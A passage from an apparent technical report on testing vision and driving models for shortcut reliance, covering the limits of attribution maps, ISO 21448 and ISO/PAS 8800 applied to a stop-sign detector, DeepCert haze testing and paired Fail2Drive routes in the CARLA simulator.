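By linearity, the marker's attribution depends only on the marker's own function, and by completeness, it equals that function's value at 0.8 minus its value at 0. Model A ignores the marker, so the attribution is 0. The attribution is also 0 for model B, but making the marker slightly brighter or darker changes that model's score by 0.3. For model C the attribution is 0.4, even though the model behaves exactly like model A near this X-ray. So an attribution of 0 doesn't show that a model ignores small changes in the marker, and a positive attribution doesn't show that a brighter marker would raise the score.

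The proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting its behaviour farther from the image, towards the baseline. The model must be flexible enough to allow this adjustment, as neural networks are, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the tester is asking about.

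Therefore, no rule for reading such attributions can reliably tell whether a model depends on a feature for inputs close to the image. If a rule flags every dependent model with probability at least 90%, it also flags some independent models with probability at least 90%. A rule that ignored the map and flagged 90% of models at random would do as well.

Attribution maps still support some inferences. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the image and on the baseline. In a model that adds up its features, like the three above, an attribution equals the effect of replacing the feature by its baseline value, so the 0.4 for model C correctly predicts what erasing the marker would do. This can fail when features interact, as in the capped detector, where the marker's attribution was 0.5 but erasing it did nothing. The plain gradient reliably predicts the effect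 of sufficiently small changes, but not of large ones like erasing a marker. The guarantee that DeGrave and colleagues cite holds in one direction, because a feature that the model never uses has a gradient of zero everywhere and so gets no attribution.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks than for the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues found that in a very simple family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction of change between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at predicting which way the output would move and whether the feature was among the 20% with the largest effect.

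Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, a similar local method, did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments treated single pixels as features and tested ten per image. A laterality marker covers many pixels, so the experiments don't show how often a map is right about the whole marker, although the theorem does extend to groups of features.

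### Using maps to choose the edits

An edited X-ray shows directly what happens to the output when the marker changes, at least for the X-rays the tester edited. An engineer needs this evidence to claim that the classifier doesn't depend on markers. A map can't replace it, for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues give, and they recommend the similar approach of running the model many times on changed inputs. But somebody first has to think of the marker, and a map can help with that.

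DeGrave and colleagues first used attribution maps, which highlighted markers and shoulders, then edited those features and measured the effect. When maps are used this way, a false alarm does little harm because the edit has no effect, but a missed shortcut is never tested and goes unnoticed. Maps are therefore a good source of attributes to test but poor evidence that nothing else needs testing.

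Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the class that the shortcut favours. A tester with no particular shortcut in mind has to look at many images instead. If a mark appears in 1% of X-rays, a random sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including it, and it takes about 300 to raise the chance to 95%. Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, told the Allen School that a system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems appear only over many.

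Some shortcuts have no location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check whether one kind of shortcut is enough to separate the positive X-rays in a data set from the negative ones. Differences in sharpness and contrast were enough in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness affects the whole image, much like the blurred backgrounds that the maps handled badly. Testers should therefore edit sharpness, contrast and the patient's position regardless of what the maps show.

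Newer image editors also reduce the need to name an attribute in advance. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, still start from a named attribute, such as the patient's sex or race, and test whether a chest X-ray classifier's predictions depend on it. Bender and Morik (2026) argue in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* that attribution maps often miss geometric and global features, and their program can start without a named attribute. It splits the internal description of an image in a model such as CLIP into separate directions, then reverses one direction at a time and generates the resulting image. A person looks at the images to see what each direction means, which is easier than guessing the attributes in advance.

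The method made about 64 edited images per second, compared with about 0.02 for several older ones. But on a synthetic task with squares, only 17.5% of its edits both changed the classifier's answer and made a real change to the relevant content, compared with 36% for the best of the slower methods. Bender and Morik tested it on those squares and on photographs of faces. Finding a direction in CLIP that separates blond hair from dark does not show whether the method would find a laterality marker in an X-ray.

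## A stop-sign detector under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

In the tests described so far, the tester decides which attributes to change. Engineers who build driving systems have a procedure to guide that decision in two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448 is a safety standard from 2022, and ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification from December 2024 that extends it to AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), an example that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in January 2025, applies the specification to a stop-sign detector. Its list of conditions has 1,728 combinations, none of which changes the scenery behind the sign.

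### Hazards when nothing is broken

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It assumes the car is safe when everything works as intended. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that this isn't enough for a system that has to sense its surroundings, because such a system can misread a scene and act dangerously while every component works as designed. It adds that this matters particularly for functions that use machine learning.

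In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance, such as a sensor with a short range or a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency and starts a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

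A shortcut fits this scheme. Suppose that nearly all the stop signs in a detector's training images stood in front of trees or sky, and that the detector came to rely on this. The chain from condition to harm could then look like this:

1. The car approaches a stop sign in front of a red brick wall. The wall is the triggering condition.
2. The wall activates the functional insufficiency, which is the detector's reliance on trees and sky.
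3. The detector reports no sign. ISO 21448 calls this an output insufficiency.
4. The car doesn't brake, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. Another car is crossing the junction, so the failure to brake can cause a collision.
6. Harm follows if neither driver can prevent the collision in time.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, refine this model by classifying each condition by whether it affects the system's input and whether it affects how likely the hazardous behaviour is to cause harm. An obstacle in the lane affects both. Slippery asphalt makes harm more likely but doesn't change what the camera records. The obstacle's colour changes the camera image but doesn't affect the harm, and it may or may not cause a particular missed detection. Colour is therefore an irrelevant attribute that can also be a triggering condition, so engineers who follow ISO 21448 have reason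 to look for such attributes.

### How engineers find and judge triggering conditions

Under clause 7 of ISO 21448, engineers identify the insufficiencies and the conditions that could activate them, then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, this judgement requires estimating how likely the resulting hazards are. The engineers compare the risk with an acceptance criterion they set earlier under clause 6, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. If the risk is too high, they improve the system, restrict where it can operate or hand control back to the driver. If it is acceptable, they test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and continue to monitor the system after release.

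ISO 21448 calls a condition a potential triggering condition until someone establishes that it can cause the hazardous reaction. An invariance test can establish this. If the detector misses the sign in front of the wall but finds it when the tester replaces the wall with trees, the wall was at least part of the trigger. If the detector finds the sign both times, the wall did not cause a miss in that image but could still cause one in others.

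Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (safety of the intended functionality), applied clause 7 of ISO 21448 to a program that plans a car's path on German motorways. They used methods that the standard recommends, such as studying the intended operating conditions, the system's architecture and the extreme values of its parameters. The triggering conditions they found included wrong-way drivers and a stationary queue just beyond the six seconds that the planner looks ahead. Combining extreme values of wind, road friction, vehicle load and other parameters required too many simulations, so they tested extremes only in pairs and left most other parameters at their usual values.

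Engineers can identify the stationary queue as a problem because they know the planner looks six seconds ahead, but they have no comparable way to identify a brick wall as a problem from a neural network's weights. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 suggests translating the risk limit for a highly automated vehicle into a performance level for each component, but is vague about how to do it.

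### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both older standards to AI. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, and rules for managing data. It also explains how to build an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in cars and changes too fast for the document to set detailed requirements. It therefore doesn't list irrelevant attributes or set a tolerance for a flip rate.

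But its requirements for verification do cover shortcuts in general terms. According to Hawkins, verification must provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A detector that responds to road junctions as well as to stop signs could meet every written requirement on a test set in which all the stop signs are at junctions, so the developer needs separate evidence for the absence of unintended behaviour. The requirement doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or which tests would provide it.

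ISO/PAS 8800 also asks developers to derive test cases with established software testing methods. One of these divides the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the system should handle in the same way, and tests a few members of each. This saves work for ordinary software because a programmer can often see from the code that the program treats the whole group alike. A neural network may respond differently to members of the same class, such as a stop sign in front of trees and the same sign in front of a wall.

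A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has an annex with headings on verifying feature selection and on attention or saliency maps, among other measures. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance that developers don't have to follow.

Both documents are under revision, but the published versions still apply. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October, it registered two projects for a full standard to follow that document, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. A new edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July, according to ISO's project page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. DIN, the German standards body, has been preparing a separate report since June, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which may add other examples from the car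 industry to BSI's stop-sign detector.

### Requirements for the stop-sign detector

The example starts with the whole vehicle. A safety analysis sets the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins doesn't give a figure. From this, the speed of the car, its braking performance and the camera's frame rate, the engineers derive three requirements for the detector:

- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
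- It must not report a stop sign where there is none, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 80 metres in about six seconds. At an assumed 30 frames per second, the camera captures the sign in about 180 frames, and the detector may miss nine of them. If misses were independent, each with a 5% chance, the probability of missing ten particular frames in a row would be about one in ten trillion.

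Shortcuts make misses dependent from frame to frame, because the wall behind a sign is there for most of the approach. A detector could find 19 of every 20 signs in every frame, miss the twentieth in all of them, and still detect the sign in 95% of frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that one missed frame is usually harmless, because the car can brake harder afterwards, while a persistent miss leads to a collision. A requirement that limits the number of signs missed for an entire approach would protect against shortcuts better than one that sets a percentage of frames.

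The engineers then combine the three requirements into one measure, mean average precision (mAP), which must be at least 0.90. It is based on precision, the share of the detector's reports that are right, and recall, the share of the real signs that it finds. A report counts as right if its box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

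To calculate average precision, a program sorts the detector's reports from most to least confident and records the precision each time another real sign turns up. It then averages these values over all the real signs, counting zero for any sign the detector never finds. If there are four signs and the reports are right, right, wrong and right, in order of confidence, the precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three signs found. The missed sign counts as 0, so the average precision is 2.75/4, or about 0.69. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object types. Some versions also smooth the values or average over several overlap thresholds.

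An mAP of 0.90 doesn't guarantee detection in 95% of frames. A detector that makes no false detections but finds only 90% of the signs scores 0.90, and it misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows, unless most of the missed signs are more than 80 metres away. Hawkins says developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements. The example explains what this involves for the sign's position but doesn't show the justification for the 95% requirement.

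### Images from German roads

The detector must reach an mAP of 0.90 in all the conditions in this table:

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

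There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data must include samples of every viable one. That presumably excludes some that can't occur, but Hawkins doesn't say how many remain. The engineers have about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of about 1,200 per type. Even if the stop-sign images were spread evenly over the table, there would be less than one for each of the 1,728 combinations, and a meaningful mAP needs many.

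The engineers had too few images with heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. They used a simple formula for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and checked a random sample of the generated images. The LANCE experiments showed that generative editors can change more than the tester intends, so the sample would have to be large enough to catch an editor that sometimes alters the sign or its surroundings.

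The images came from German roads, although the car is meant for the United Kingdom. The engineers removed the signs that don't exist on British roads and noted that the car's own camera has the same resolution as the one used in Germany and performs comparably. These checks don't cover the scenery. Signs usually stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain. A detector that learned from full camera frames to expect stop signs on the right would do well on held-out German images and worse in Britain, and no row of the table would explain the difference.

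The detector is a YOLO ("you only look once") model, which finds and labels all the objects in an image in a single pass. To save time, the engineers start with a network from an autonomous truck's perception system and continue training it. This is common practice, but the truck's training data could contain shortcuts, and the example's data requirements apply only to the new images. The engineers train many candidates, keep those that meet both mAP requirements, and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. Candidates that score equally well on such measures can still perform differently under untested conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 copies of ResNet-50.

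### How DeepCert finds the haze level

People who didn't work on the detector assembled a separate set of images for the final tests. The set included difficult combinations that experts suggested, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light. Hawkins identifies fog as particularly hard for the car's sensors and uses a method called DeepCert to find how much fog the detector can tolerate.

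Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, simulate haze by mixing every pixel with a uniform haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original pixel, x′ is the hazy one and ε is the haze level. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 every pixel has the haze colour. Haze multiplies the difference between any two pixels by 1 − ε. If a white letter has a brightness of 0.9 in one colour channel and the red around it has 0.3, the difference is 0.6 without haze and 0.3 at ε = 0.5.

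For each image, DeepCert searches for the haze level at which the network's answer becomes wrong. It first checks that the answer is right without haze, then tests 0.5 and keeps halving the interval. One image in the 2021 experiments had a limit of about 0.623. The network is right at 0.5, wrong at 0.75, wrong at 0.625 and right at 0.5625, so the limit lies between 0.5625 and 0.625. After nine tests the interval is less than 0.002 wide. Once DeepCert has the limit for every image, it can plot the share of right answers at each haze level.

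The search could miss a failure at a low haze level if the network recovers at a higher one. To rule this out, Paterson and colleagues can also use Marabou, a program that treats the network and the haze formula as a set of mathematical constraints. It looks for any haze level up to a chosen maximum at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If there is none, the right label is guaranteed to score highest at every level up to that maximum. The method is slow and works only for certain networks. The researchers ran it on two small networks with 30 images, and it found the same limits as the ordinary search every time.

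Their results for small networks that classify German speed-limit signs also show why a tester should look at the failures. The two best networks were almost unaffected by haze on one of the seven signs, apparently 50 km/h, because they also classified a blank image as that sign. Two of the simpler networks tolerated the same amount of pixel noise on one image, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other (0.451 against 0.225).

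In the BSI example, the chosen detector keeps its mAP at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. This result may come from a speed-limit classifier instead of a stop-sign detector, because Hawkins calls the detector "Model 3b" and one of the speed-limit classifiers in the 2021 experiments is Model 3B. In those experiments, Paterson and colleagues measured accuracy on images of 32 × 32 pixels, not mAP. If the curve is theirs, it illustrates the method but isn't evidence about a YOLO model. This does little harm, since the example is meant to show how the steps of ISO/PAS 8800 fit together, but the 0.5 isn't a reliable finding about stop signs.

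A haze level is also hard to translate into weather. The formula applies the same haze to the whole image, but real fog hides distant objects more. A common approximation is ε = 1 − e^(−βd), where d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. A haze level of 0.5 for a sign 80 metres away then corresponds to a visibility of roughly 350 metres, where visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the sign's haze level falls to 0.5 only when the car is about 23 metres away. The detector would meet its requirement at that distance, but not over most of the 80 metres. The example doesn't define low, medium and high fog by haze level, so a reader can't tell whether the detector passes the fog row of the table.

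DeepCert is still a sensible way to test a degrading condition such as fog, because it finds the level at which the detector stops working. Engineers can then restrict the system to lighter fog, an option Hawkins mentions.

### What 1,728 combinations leave out

Almost everything in the table is a degrading condition. Bright light and perhaps light rain or minor damage come closest to irrelevant attributes, since a person can still read the sign easily. These are reasonable things to test, and crashes of driver-assistance systems in glare and fog show that they matter on real roads. But the table contains none of these attributes:

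- the scenery behind the sign
- the post it stands on, and other signs on the same post
- the side of the road
- nearby objects of a similar colour or shape
- the season, such as autumn leaves or snow on the ground

A detector can pass in all 1,728 combinations while relying on a feature that they don't vary. For example, if every stop sign in the test set is at an ordinary junction, a detector that needs to see the junction will do well in rain, fog and glare but miss a temporary stop sign beside roadworks. The requirement on false reports would expose this detector only if it also reports stop signs at junctions that have none, and the test set includes such junctions.

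The table might even encourage shortcuts. Signs that are half hidden, in fog or in the dark give a detector less information, so during training it benefits from using the junction or the post. People also use such clues, and Xiao and colleagues didn't count this as a fault when the object is unclear. But the network may keep using them when the sign is in plain view, which would make a clear sign in an unusual place harder to detect. Engineers could check for this by comparing the flip rate for scenery before and after training on degraded images.

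If the engineers test every combination, adding five kinds of scenery to the table would raise the total to 8,640. Adding three kinds of post and two sides of the road would bring it to 51,840, about as many as all the images they have. Testing pairs, as Conrad and Schildbach did, takes far fewer combinations. The six features in the table have 183 pairs of levels, and each image shows 15 pairs at once, so a few dozen well-chosen combinations can cover them all. However, a test of pairs can miss combinations of three features, such as the experts' suggestion of fog, a partly hidden sign and poor light.

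An invariance test takes even less work, because the engineers can replace the scenery in the clear images they already have and don't need the full table. DeepCert's formula would work almost unchanged. C would be the matching pixel of another scene instead of a haze colour, and the formula would apply only outside the sign. For ε between 0 and 1, the background would look like a double exposure. At ε = 1 the result is an ordinary background swap, with the usual doubts about pasted edges and lighting.

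### Whether the list would grow

One short example is not a fair basis for judging ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins says that the table is simplified, that the example doesn't address every requirement, and that it shows a single pass through a process developers would repeat many times. ISO/PAS 8800 does include the requirement about unintended functionality, although the example has no test for it. ISO 21448 calls for a search for unknown hazardous scenarios in clause 11 and for monitoring after release in clause 13. An engineer could reasonably say that the first list is supposed to be incomplete, and that developers will add scenery once analysis or experience on the road shows that it matters.

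*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) derives requirements under ISO/PAS 8800 for a system that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. Under one of them, the system's accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. This is close to a requirement for invariance to scenery, but it compares averages over different images, which can hide flips, as in the pavement example of Fawkes and Evans. A stricter requirement would compare the system's decisions on the same road with different surroundings.

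The defence depends on whether the repeated process would reveal the effect of scenery. Automated searches can help if they vary the scenery. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates scenarios in a simulator and flags those in which a navigation system breaks its safety limits, as candidates for the standard's category of unknown hazardous scenarios. It describes scenes by their layout, including conditions such as clutter or a narrow passage. That suits a system that plans a path, but a search over layouts won't find a detector's weakness involving brick walls.

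Data from the road has a different problem, because a car that misses a stop sign doesn't record the miss. The manufacturer has to learn of it from another source, such as a map that shows the sign or a driver who brakes when the system doesn't. An investigator then has a few images in which the weather, light, scenery and post are all unusual, and has to edit these features one at a time to find the cause. An investigator who relies only on the table of conditions will probably attribute a missed sign on a rainy day in front of a brick wall to the rain.

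Engineers using Hawkins's method for choosing features could have put scenery on their first list without waiting for an accident. They are supposed to consider the fragility of machine learning as well as the operating environment, and by January 2025, experiments published more than four years earlier had shown that image classifiers are sensitive to backgrounds.

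## Paired routes for driving models in the CARLA simulator

Changing the scenery behind a stop sign in a photograph shows whether a detector still finds the sign, but not what the car would do. Many newer driving models have no separate sign detector and turn camera images directly into a planned path and speed. Each decision changes what the cameras record next, so researchers test these models in closed loop, where the model drives a simulated car and the simulator responds to its actions. Most use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

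The usual CARLA benchmarks contain the same kinds of scenario as the models' training data, so a high score may only reflect memory. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of new routes to measure how much worse models drive when something is unfamiliar. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One is an ordinary CARLA route and the other contains a single change. The routes average 219 metres and contain one scenario each, so a failure has one likely cause. There are 17 kinds of scenario in four groups:

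| Group | Kinds | Example of an ordinary route | Example of its changed partner | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to ignore | 5 | Open road | Construction site beside the lane | Drive on in both |
| Reasons to brake | 5 | Pedestrian crosses | Deer crosses | Brake in both |
| Obstacles to steer around | 3 | Standard construction site in the lane | The same site without its warning sign | Go around in both |
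| New behaviour | 4 | Open road | Trucks block the whole road | Drive on, then stop and wait |

Only the routes for new behaviour require the model to respond differently than on their paired routes, much like the directional tests of Ribeiro and colleagues. The other three groups work like invariance tests, except that they compare how well the car drove rather than two individual outputs.

### What the scores count

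The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as a collision or a red light. If the penalty for a collision were 0.6, a car that finished the route after one collision would score 60. The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car completes without an infraction that counts as failure. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two in their harmonic mean:

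harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

The harmonic mean of driving score and success rate is close to the lower of the two when they are far apart, and it is 0 whenever no run succeeds. A model that hits something on every run but still finishes the route could have a driving score of 60 and a harmonic mean of 0. So a harmonic mean of 0 means that every run failed, but the car may still have covered most of the route.

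A safe stop earns little credit under either score. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a safety layer that checks a driving model's planned path before the car follows it. The check alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often had no alternative to stopping. The driving score can even be higher for a model that crashes than for one that stops. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed two parked cars too close together for a car to pass safely between them. The model SimLingo hit them in all 12 runs and had an average driving score of 52.2, while TransFuser++ (TF++) stopped in all 12 and averaged 40.6. Fail2Drive avoids this problem on its fully blocked roads by removing the obstacle after 60 seconds, so a car that waits can still finish.

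### Why a rule-based expert drives the routes

A failure on a changed route counts against a model only if the route is possible to drive. To check this, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an existing driving program to handle the new scenarios. The resulting program, PDMLite-F2D, follows hand-written rules and gets the exact positions of all objects from the simulator. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so the changes did not make the routes much harder for a program with that information.

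The expert's failures are less informative. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine partly in the lane, always leaving at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, although the model HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20 of 36. A tester who relied on the expert would have wrongly concluded that the road was blocked. Bulat and colleagues instead measure the gap to decide whether a route is passable.

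An expert's success on a route also doesn't prove that a car's cameras record enough to solve it. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) used a similar expert to train SimLingo, but let the expert plan only around road users within SimLingo's field of view, so that it would not teach reactions to vehicles the camera couldn't see.

### Results for seven models

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models on every route with three random seeds each. TF++ combines a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. PlanT 2.0 gets the positions of objects from the simulator instead of using images.

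| Model | Input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TF++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
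| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The average drop is 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points. A small drop does not mean that a model drives well. Orion had the smallest drop but failed on more than half of the changed routes, while PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop and still succeeded more often than Orion.

Newer models drive the ordinary routes almost perfectly but have a similar gap. In tests reported in *AutoAgent0*, success fell from 95.0% to 75.0% for BridgeDrive and from 93.3% to 70.7% for TFv6. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved results by adding perception tools and separately programmed driving skills to existing models. With AutoMoT, success over all 200 routes rose from 64% to 82%, then to 89% after they revised the system using Fail2Drive routes. The 82% is better evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar situations,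 because the later revisions could target failures on the test itself. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on their scenarios for this reason.

They analysed the four models with a harmonic mean above 70 on the ordinary routes in more detail. This table shows the relative change in harmonic mean between the ordinary and the changed routes:

| Group | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TF++ | PlanT 2.0 |
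|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to ignore | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% |
| Reasons to brake | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
| Obstacles to steer around | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
| New behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% |

Relative changes are hard to interpret for the weaker models. UniAD's harmonic mean for steering around obstacles rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13.

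Objects the model should ignore did the least harm, and some of the small changes in that row may be noise. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 67.3% ± 2.1 points for SimLingo on a benchmark of 220 routes. The variation is probably larger for a group of only about 25 of the 100 pairs.

But the high scores did not reflect some reactions to these objects. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on average when an irrelevant object was near the road. When a construction site was in a neighbouring lane, SimLingo slowed as if to change lanes, then usually drove on. PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were in its own lane, and also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line. An invariance test that compared the car's speed and path on the two routes, with a tolerance for each, would count these reactions as failures even when the car finished without a collision.

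The models also handled most of the unfamiliar reasons to brake. HiP-AD and TF++ were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, upright legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered parts of stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of the scenarios, up from 6%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises, so a tester who looked only at the infractions might have blamed the sign detection.

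### When a familiar prop goes missing

TF++'s harmonic mean at construction sites fell from 33 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in place. Both models had apparently learned to go around a familiar prop, and they did not go around the site when that prop was missing.

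The result for PlanT 2.0 is stronger evidence than the result for TF++. PlanT 2.0 succeeded every time with the cones and failed every time without them, and poor perception can't explain the failure because the model was given the exact positions of the remaining objects. TF++ was already doing badly with the sign in place, so its performance had less room to fall. Both results probably come from very few routes, since 100 pairs divided among 17 kinds of scenario is about six pairs each.

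The models had the same weakness with other obstacles. With large, clearly visible objects that CARLA doesn't normally put in the road, the harmonic mean was about 12 for three of the models and 23 for TF++. TF++ failed to mark an obstacle as an object even though the obstacle appeared in its laser measurements. On a fully blocked road, TF++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed.

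The hardest scenario was a wall across the whole road. In four of its five cases, the wall carried a full-size picture of a road. The harmonic mean of all four models fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. A score of 0 means that every run failed, including those at the wall without a picture of a road, so the picture doesn't fully explain the failures. The lasers of TF++ should also have detected a flat surface whatever was printed on it. None of the models had learned to stop for an unfamiliar object that fills the road.

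### Ignoring distractors and responding to the right cause

TF++ had the highest harmonic mean of the seven models on routes with objects to ignore, 93.7, but it could not get past a construction site that had no warning sign. An engineer who tested only the routes with objects to ignore would miss this failure and conclude that the model responds to what is in its lane and not to irrelevant objects nearby.

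A made-up rule shows how both results can be true of one model. Suppose a car changes lanes if there is a warning sign in its lane and otherwise drives on. It will correctly drive past a construction site in the opposite lane, a crowd on the pavement and a poster of a child. It will also drive into any obstacle that has no warning sign. A car that instead brakes for anything unusual near the road would stop at a wall, but also at a poster.

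So the engineer needs two kinds of test. The first keeps the road clear and adds a familiar cue, such as cones beside the lane, and the car should drive on. The second keeps the road blocked and removes the cue, and the car should still avoid the obstacle. PlanT 2.0 failed both kinds, since it swerved around the mailbox, which stood where a cone might stand, and didn't go around the site without cones. TF++ failed only the second kind.

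Training can make a model better at routes that need new behaviour but worse at routes with objects to ignore. Zhong and colleagues gave SimLingo extra training with corrections from an expert, collected when it was about to fail or had just failed. Its harmonic mean rose from 31.2 to 62.0 on routes that need new behaviour and fell from 86.8 to 80.7 on routes with objects to ignore. They suspect that the model became too cautious near construction sites and ran out of time. The six-point drop is weaker evidence than the 31-point gain, since it could be partly noise and their version of SimLingo also used a different language model. The extra training did little for the wall, where the success rate reached only 20%.

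The trade-off was more extreme for a warehouse robot. Bulat and colleagues tested it at gaps between stacks of cartons, some wide enough to pass through and some too narrow. The original model stopped in all 15 runs at the narrow gaps but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs at the wide ones. After further training on other kinds of obstacle, it passed cleanly in all 35 runs at the wide gaps but hit the cartons in all 15 runs at the narrow ones.

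Their measure, decision accuracy, is the average of how often the robot passes cleanly where it can and how often it stops where it can't. A robot that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5. Across the three kinds of gap they tested, the extra training raised decision accuracy from 0.34 to 0.50, even though the robot no longer stopped at all. A safety case therefore needs a separate limit for each rate, because a good average can hide the loss of one.

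### What pairing removes from the measurement

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues had earlier used paired simulation to compare image classifiers in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022). They placed 92 models of everyday objects in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. They produced 272,000 images by varying one thing at a time: the object's rotation, its size, the camera's position around it, the camera's height, or another object blocking the view. They compared the two main types of image network, using ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and Swin (a transformer) in pairs with similar size and accuracy.

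Networks trained on photographs may do badly on any simulated image, and one may do worse than another for reasons unrelated to rotation or size. To control for this, Ruiz and colleagues chose an easy reference condition, such as an object at full size, and kept only the images that a network got right there. They then measured the share of these that it still got right after the rotation or size changed. For example, if network A is right on 90 of 100 reference images and still right on 63 of those after the change, it keeps 70% of its right answers. If network B is right on 60 and then 48, it keeps 80%, so B is more stable even though A has more right answers at the end.

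ConvNeXt was generally more stable when the object was small or the camera saw it from an unusual angle, and Swin was slightly more stable when something blocked the view. Both lost many of their correct answers, and even the best ConvNeXt kept only about 73% of them when the camera looked straight down at the object.

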